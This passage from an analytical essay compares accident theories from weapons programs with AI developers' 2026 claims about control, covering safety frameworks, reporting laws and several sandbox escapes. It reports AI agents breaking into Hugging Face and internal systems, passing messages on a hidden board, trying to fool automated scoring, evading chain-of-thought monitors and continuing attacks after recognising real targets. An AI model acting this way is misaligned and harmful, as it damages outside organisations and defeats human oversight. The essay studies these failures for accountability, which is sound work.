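On 25 October a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he had mistaken for an intruder. The shot set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, signalling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Soon afterwards an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters went up to intercept it but did not fire. On 28 October a radar crew reported a missile attack from Cuba because someone had loaded a test tape simulating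 one just as a real satellite came into view.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this record better. The abstract of a talk he gave on the work, *Limits of safety*, lists three reasons. Extra safety devices often created hidden shared failures, one failure quickly led to others, and groups within the organisation had their own interests, which limited what it learned from accidents.

No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, however, and Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could be evidence of either good luck or a well-defended system. La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. One way to judge is by what stopped each event. The officer on the runway and the people who checked the radar report belonged to the American system, which counts somewhat in its favour. The Soviet pilots did not, so the spy plane incident is the clearest case of luck.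 Sagan's own verdict was mixed. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the commands performed worse than people knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

His evidence strongly supports the narrower claim that the public had heard of few of these events and that the clean official record made the weapons look safer than they were.

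### A secret program with a deadline

Perrow's theory predicts that a secret weapons program in a hurry will have accidents that no amount of effort can completely prevent, but only if the plant is complex and tightly coupled. Deadlines would make small failures more frequent and so give them more chances to combine. The Sverdlovsk leak does not fit this well. If Alibek's account is right, the leak resulted from a missing filter and a missing logbook entry. Perrow would call this a component failure and consider it preventable. He gives three other reasons why organisations fail to prevent such accidents, all of which fit Sverdlovsk: the organisations are under pressure to produce, the investigators have a stake in the findings, and outsiders suffer much of the harm.

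High-reliability theory predicts that a program's safety depends on how it is run. A secret military program can have discipline, money and long training, but it is less likely to put safety ahead of a deadline, and secrecy limits what one site can learn from another. This fits the difference between Compound 19 and Fort Detrick, where Arnold Wedum's group studied laboratory infections for years and eventually reduced them. The theory also suggests that a program will be less safe when it is racing a rival than in calmer times.

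If Vaughan's account is right, an organisation's files from before a disaster should contain a series of smaller warnings, each with a sincere explanation of why it was acceptable. The VX tests at Dugway come close to this pattern. The Army could not account for most of the nerve agent it sprayed in 1962, but it kept spraying until sheep died six years later. Secrecy should make the problem worse, because it hides the warnings from outsiders who have not grown used to them.

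Sagan adds that a weapons program may avoid discussing safety even with people who could help. In *More Will Be Worse*, he warned that new nuclear states might not want to discuss it in detail with the United States for fear of exposing their weaknesses.

All of these accounts predict more accidents under secrecy and time pressure, so an accident in a secret, rushed program is poor evidence for any one of them over the others. They differ more about the remedy. Perrow would close or redesign the plant. High-reliability researchers would change how people run it, and Vaughan's work suggests bringing in reviewers who have not already come to treat earlier warning signs as acceptable.

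### Could the theories be wrong?

No number of years without an accident can disprove a theory that says accidents are inevitable but rare. Perrow also admitted that his argument may be circular, because he may have rated some systems as complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew that they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues list cases that do not fit his ratings. He puts airliners in his most dangerous category, although they have a very low accident rate, and mining in a safer one, although it has killed a great many people. Perrow himself narrows the theory further by saying that the disasters that followed his book, *Challenger*, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the poison gas leak at Bhopal, were all avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes. Bourrier (2011), who is sympathetic to the high-reliability school, agrees that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents.

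Measuring complexity and coupling before looking at the accidents makes Perrow's theory testable, at least for plants that resemble one another. He cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that did this for the petroleum industry and supported the theory.

The high-reliability school has the opposite weakness. According to Bourrier, its researchers first decided which organisations counted as highly reliable, then studied what those organisations had in common. Nobody had checked whether careless organisations had some of the same habits. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any dangerous business still in operation would meet this test, since one could imagine it failing at any second.

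Normalisation of deviance is easiest to see after a disaster, when investigators know which warning mattered. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components that were critical to its survival, counting those with backups, and at any time it was flying with over 3,000 waivers (permissions to fly with a problem unresolved). Most of those waivers never led to anyone being hurt. Perrow complains that investigators who find two faults after an accident seldom visit plants that have the same faults but have had no accident. His complaint also applies to people who look for this pattern elsewhere, such as in the warnings before an incident at the AI company OpenAI in July 2026. To show that going ahead despite a warning was a sign of overconfidence, an investigator would also have to look at cases where people went ahead and the warning turned out to be harmless.

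## What AI developers claim about control, and who can check

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish far more of their claims about control than any weapons program did. These claims usually appear in a developer's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards those abilities require. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. These documents are good evidence of what a company was willing to claim but weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the company usually chose the tests and wrote up the results.

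### Acceptable risk without a number

Four developers have described the risk that remains after their safeguards in quite different terms.

| Developer | Description of the remaining risk | Who decides whether it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible, for sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
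| OpenAI, September 2026 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", for its model GPT-6 Astra | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Reduced to an acceptable level, with no number | An internal governance body |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model lies in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty | The company |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A model in the middle tier does long tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as exploratory.

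OpenAI will release a model only if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels". Its framework gives numbers for the size of a severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but it gives no probability that would count as acceptable. Other parts of the framework are careful. OpenAI treats a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule the danger out.

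OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under an older, voluntary document, its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's evidence for releasing it anyway. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems to cheat. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests with its safeguards off, and Astra never did.

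This is evidence of improvement, but it cannot support a claim of near-total control. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 tests would still be consistent with a rate of 3%, and no attempts in 1,000 tests with a rate of 0.3%. The tests were also based on an incident that had already happened, so they may provide little evidence about other kinds of failure. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave better in tests. OpenAI acknowledged this problem six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

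Anthropic makes its claims about control in risk reports, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires. Its *Risk Report*, the first under the current policy, assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's models, given their abilities and the company's safeguards. A separate report on sabotage acknowledges some residual risk, which it calls "very low but not negligible", but one reader might take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. Anthropic also conceded in February 2026 that it had become harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

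Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 relies partly on automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. The company expects that these monitors will no longer be enough once models can plan around them. OpenAI depends on similar monitors and reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. If models in general learn to evade monitors, this safeguard will weaken at several companies at once.

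xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, publishes less than the other three. Its framework of August 2025 is unusual in giving a number, but the number is a poor measure of control. A model could lie in 49% of the cases and still pass, and a model that never lied in the test might still break out of a sandbox.

### Models that only the company uses

Most published claims are about models already for sale, but a developer's newest and least understood models have usually not been released yet. OpenAI's legal framework covers the models it has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases".

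In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That may well be right, but outsiders did not have that protection during the test, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains.

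The framework OpenAI had published two months earlier stated that the company's "environments are continuously monitored" and that models ran in sandboxes with limited outgoing connections. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had not monitored models' reasoning in every training and test run that used tools. Both statements can be true, because the first appeared in a passage about computer security and the second concerned monitoring the models' behavior. But few outsiders who read the framework would have guessed that some of these runs lacked such monitoring.

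*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. This is a more direct admission of overestimated control than any in the weapons record. It is also the explanation an executive would prefer, since people forgive an honest misjudgement more easily than a risk taken knowingly.

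California's attorney general disputes the explanation. His November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports the accusation of deceptive safety claims. No court has yet tested these allegations. Internal messages from before July would be the best evidence, but the state complains that OpenAI has mostly given it public material and redacted emails.

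OpenAI has since made more specific claims about its internal models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, employee use and public release as separate stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a summary of that paper, reports that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that monitors now follow everything the most capable research models do. OpenAI also says it can stop such a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. An outsider with access could check that claim by timing it, which nobody could do with "acceptable levels".

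The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. A developer racing its rivals will be tempted to save that computing power on work it considers low-risk, much as Fort Detrick rationed its airtight cabinets.

### Modest claims

Developers sometimes make modest claims about control. OpenAI no longer suggests that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. Aviation and nuclear companies use structured arguments called safety cases to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

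Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, was similarly modest about its tools. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

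Such statements are evidence against the idea that these companies are overconfident about everything. But they are easy to make, because admitting that a method is immature does not delay a product. The most important claims are those on which a release depends. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September and described safety cases as an aspiration on 28 September. The two statements are compatible, but the second is a reason to put less weight on the first.

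### Who decides, and who looks

All four companies judge for themselves whether their evidence is good enough, and they can also rewrite the standard. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in its original form when it introduced version 3.0 in February, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

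NASA also changed its turbine-blade limits in steps, each with a defensible reason. The comparison is only partly fair, because some of Anthropic's changes made its policy stricter. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

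One part of OpenAI's definition of dangerous self-improvement requires AI progress to run at five times its usual speed for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that this could allow about three years' worth of progress before the threshold is reached, since seven months at that speed equals 35 months of ordinary progress. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators. Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company "may solicit" outside advice but doesn't have to.

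The broadest outside review so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, which also ran the study of programmers, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI. It received confidential information about how the companies monitored the models and could read the models' unedited chains of thought.

METR's access makes this much better evidence than a company's own report, but the companies had to approve any confidential information that METR published. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. An evaluator in this position could still lose the access it needs to do the work.

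OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a trial that goes further. Four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, will work inside the company and assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules sensibly cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The trial will be most useful if an assessor publishes something that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

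### What the law requires

Until recently almost all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers.

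The threshold for reporting incidents has drawn the most criticism. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The text of SB 53 is somewhat broader than that, and European law is broader still.

| Law | Incidents a developer must report | Deadline |
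|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Harm on the scale above; loss of control that injures or kills anyone; theft of or tampering with a model that does so; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test for this, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours |
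| AI Act, European Union | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue over whether the clause on deception applied, but Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. The European code also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, though it is less clear how that applies to a model the developer has never released. When California sued OpenAI, the heading of its complaint cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

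### Should developers have to report smaller incidents?

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that with the reporting threshold this high, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. He is defending his own bill, but he is right that the final version leaves more to a company's discretion.

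The best argument for a lower threshold is that near misses are the main source of information about rare disasters. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. None of the incidents that have become public killed anyone, so a law that counted only mass casualties would not have recorded any of them.

Lower reporting thresholds have drawbacks. If regulators define an incident as broadly as the US once defined a pathogen "release", they could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A detailed public report could also show attackers which defences are weak. A developer that expects to be punished for each report has a reason to stop looking for incidents.

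A law could require AI developers to report any escape from a sandbox confidentially, and to give public notice of any that reached someone else's systems. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s and kept them from the regulator that punishes pilots. AI developers should also have to report how many evaluation runs they did, so that outsiders could calculate how often escapes occur.

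### Staff who report concerns

Employees often know about failures long before regulators do. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the later figure of more than 80 supports the employee's account.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or their managers, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, and it extends to contractors.

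Some companies have their own rules for raising safety concerns. Anthropic widened its policy against retaliation in February 2026 and let staff ask informally whether something might break its safety rules. OpenAI lets employees flag incidents for public disclosure, but disagreements go to its own Safety Advisory Group. An internal channel is useful for fixing mistakes but less useful when the managers are the problem, as Steve Jones found when he lost his job at the Utah disposal plant after reporting hazards.

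### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law require more of this scrutiny. Under his proposal, frontier AI developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

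David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a small competitor cannot, and a government that can block training runs could block those of Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic would also strongly influence any technical standard, since few people outside the leading companies understand their systems.

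However, the rules would bind Anthropic too, and the waiting period would most burden whichever company had the strongest model. OpenAI, its main competitor, also supports independent assessments and testing by public bodies before release, although agreement between two market leaders does not prove that a rule is fair to everyone else. The charge also does not show that the companies' claims about control can be trusted without outside checks. Lawmakers could address much of the charge by applying the rules only above high thresholds for computing power and revenue, as SB 53 does for its main duties, and by giving the companies no say in who evaluates them.

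Evaluators could also be captured if they depend on a company for access, future work or permission to publish. They could also examine the wrong things, as the inspectors at Dugway's anthrax laboratory did. An evaluator inside an AI company could make the same mistake by studying a model already on sale while the company tested a stronger one with its safeguards reduced.

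## AI test environments that failed in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot got out of their test environments. The tests measured how well a model could break into computers, and the testers expected a sandbox to keep it off the real internet. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are better documented than almost any weapons accident, because both companies published dated accounts within weeks and their computers had recorded much of what the models did.

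For three of the four, most of the questions asked about Dugway's anthrax have an answer.

| Developer of the model | What the testers assumed | What failed | Whom it harmed | Who noticed | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The sandbox would hold, and later that repairs had fixed it | The sandbox, and the response to earlier warnings | Hugging Face, and to a small extent other outside services | Hugging Face saw the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own models | 5 days to hear of the attack, 10 to hear who was behind it |
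| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access | The setup of a contractor's machines | Three organisations | Anthropic, once it searched | Three to four months for the earliest incident |
| Moonshot | The sandbox's standard settings were safe | The sandbox of an outside tester | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | The tester | Unclear |

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Most of the dates in OpenAI's case come from its August technical report. The company had an interest in how the story looked, but many of the dates reflect badly on it, which makes them easier to believe.

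- 8 May: An AI agent in training received a task that it could not finish without internet access, which OpenAI had blocked. It tried to get access and failed.
- 26 May: Other agents succeeded. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- 27 June: A security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI later learned that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service the day before.
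- 5 July: After that service crashed, staff discovered the compromise and took the service offline.
- 7 July: With repairs in place, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.
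- 16–17 July: Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI, which was a customer, got in touch to ask whether its own data was safe.
- 20 July: After another alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the attack. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. The unreleased model did most of the damage.

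The restart on 7 July is the best evidence of overestimation. OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over part of its research environment, so restarting the same kind of test made sense only if the repairs were good enough. The repairs had closed the weaknesses that staff knew about, but within about a day the agents found others. Scientists at Porton Down made a similar mistake in 1953, when they responded to John Kelly's coma by cutting the dose of sarin and continuing the tests.

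The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. People who answer security alerts see many harmless ones, and these staff apparently did not know about the stolen administrator rights, but they had worked out that the agents were passing messages to one another. When a more serious alert came eight days later, the people leading the response were still unaware of the message board or did not grasp its importance. As at NASA before the *Challenger* launch, what one group had learned did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and those signals are the first place to look for normalisation of deviance.

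OpenAI also attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances. Some test tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. This explanation is close to a claim of bad luck, and it is not very convincing. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of its tasks could not be solved, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested. OpenAI had chosen to make the main model persistent, and its staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May and again in June. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but all the conditions that led to it were in place before the restart, and somebody at OpenAI knew about most of them.

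OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. They might have, but OpenAI staff had already investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Another alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the tests.

OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts is therefore probably worth more than the new monitors. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Someone now has to show that it is safe to continue, whereas the run on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule will interrupt work often if false alarms are common, and frequent false alarms made staff at the Utah disposal plant slow to believe their monitors.

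On 19 July, after the breach of Hugging Face, agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI stopped all use of the persistent research model on 25 July, 60 days after its staff first saw disallowed internet access.

### The emails to executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the breach, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI took no extra precautions afterward.

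The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than the anonymous remark that Booth quoted about earlier incidents. It also complicates the explanation from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company had underestimated its model. According to the newspaper, the executives talked about the schedule in their answer and did not dispute that the monitoring was poor. A manager who goes ahead without disputing a risk may be knowingly accepting it, not overestimating their control. Both explanations could be true, since Pachocki may have misjudged the model while other executives gave the risk little thought.

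The emails may look more damning in hindsight than they were. A company the size of OpenAI presumably receives many internal warnings, and outsiders do not know how many of them executives set aside without harm. But this warning was specifically about monitoring during tests, which turned out to be one of the weak points.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting hazards. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that he also said the company recognised a need to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. The slowdown came after the breach, so readers can infer little from it about how executives weighed the risk beforehand. They could learn more if the full exchange were published.

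### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April.

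Six containment failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Few developers have published both the number of failures and the number of runs, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. But four of the six runs repeated the same flawed test, so they are closer to one event than to four. If they are counted as one, there were three incidents, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000.

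The denominator of the 1 in 23,500 rate is a bigger problem. It covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many of them had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, Claude broke into a real organisation in 1 of every 167 runs where it had the chance. The published rate therefore measures how often Anthropic's testing went wrong, and is little evidence of how Claude behaves once a barrier is missing.

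The test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection, and Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another incident affected 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security firm.

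Anthropic argues that its incidents differ from OpenAI's because Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's models defeated a barrier. Claude's instructions led it at first to treat the real systems it found as part of the exercise, and they set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic concludes that this was closer to an operational failure than to a training failure.

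That seems right about the barrier but only partly right about the models. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the incident with the 15 systems, Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into thinking it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it worked out that the target was real. That model was the newest of the three, which Anthropic finds encouraging, though it sensibly warns that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

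The open connection was a configuration error of a kind that careful organisations also make. Anthropic overestimated its control by treating the setup as safe without checking it. It acknowledges that it could have tested the connections before the runs began and read the records during them. It did neither well enough, and evidence of the break-ins went unnoticed in its own files for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

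Anthropic calls its review "proactive", which is true in the sense that nobody had complained, but OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might still be unaware of its own incidents. Dugway's laboratory likewise retested its stored anthrax only after a private company had found live spores in a shipment. Both searches quickly found failures that had gone unnoticed for months or years.

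### Meta and Moonshot

Meta's case became public in early August and looks much like Anthropic's. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that Meta was also working with Irregular and that a fault in the test environment's setup caused the incident. The accounts of this case are short and second-hand, so the cause is less certain than in Anthropic's. If they are accurate, it was another configuration error, but they give no sign of how confident Meta had been in the setup.

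The failures may have had a shared cause. Two competing developers had hired the same contractor, and the test environments it supplied failed at both companies. A customer comparing the two companies' tests might have assumed they were independent.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Moonshot's flagship model, Kimi K3, escaped from a sandbox while an outside research firm, Frontier Security, was testing it. The firm announced the escape on 6 August. The UK government's AI Security Institute had developed the sandbox. According to 衡宇, the model used its access to look up answers on public websites and attacked nobody.

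The two organisations then blamed each other. The institute said that its software was a kit that users had to configure, and that it had published instructions for doing so. Frontier Security answered that it had used the standard settings. Both statements can be true. Each side seems to have assumed that the other was responsible for securing the sandbox, roughly as happened between Anthropic and Irregular. When two organisations share a barrier, one of them needs to be clearly responsible for testing it.

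Frontier Security also argued that the escape showed that Kimi K3 lacks protections other leading models have. This comparison is doubtful because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further weeks before, though with some of their safeguards off. The case is more informative about sandboxes than about Kimi K3. It isn't evidence that Moonshot overestimated its control, because Moonshot had made no claim about a sandbox run by someone else.

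### What the companies said in their defence

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied that they had deliberately switched off safeguards for the tests and that the safeguards on their public products would have caught the behaviour.

In OpenAI's early experiments after the incident, putting the model into the setup that customers use cut its tendency to attack outside the test's limits to less than 1% of what it had been. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At 1% of the original rate, about seven would still have taken part. They might have achieved nothing without the others' help, or one might have been enough to carry out the attack.

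The defence also concerns the safeguards, whereas it was the sandbox that failed. With the safeguards off, containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox, so it needed to be stronger than usual. Anthropic criticises itself on this point, writing that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". OpenAI's technical report is less consistent. It explains at length how the environment failed, but its contents page still lists such tests as "conducted in a secure environment".

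Both companies disclosed their incidents, although no law clearly required them to. OpenAI announced its role the day after it found the link, which is very fast by the standards of the weapons programs. But it may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and its investigation had found an internet address belonging to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI.

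The organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet for longer. That makes its disclosure the better evidence of candour, although by then every developer had reason to expect questions about its own tests.

### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days working at OpenAI's premises in August or shortly before. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay them.

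Outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. OpenAI reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's researchers had the same records and more time, so the investigators' different conclusion is a good argument for letting outsiders look.

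The investigation is much less useful for judging whether OpenAI overestimated its control. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's response, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the sighting in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions that matter most here, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July.

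The investigators acknowledged other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted every important removal. They could not run the unreleased model. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Nobody could read all that in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and interpreting the conduct of the agents under investigation too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have if it had.

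*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) praised the researchers but objected that OpenAI, which built the model, had decided who investigated and what they saw. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He also wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' goals changed greatly on its last visit, when OpenAI supplied much fuller data. Only one visit had originally been planned, and if the team had stopped there, its published conclusions would have been substantially wrong.

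OpenAI's own report is incomplete too. It omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap, reporting that OpenAI allowed the agents only one method of solving each task and told them that any other would fail. OpenAI's agents ignored the limits they had been given, whereas Claude had been given no limit on where to look. This supports Anthropic's claim that the two companies' incidents were different in kind.

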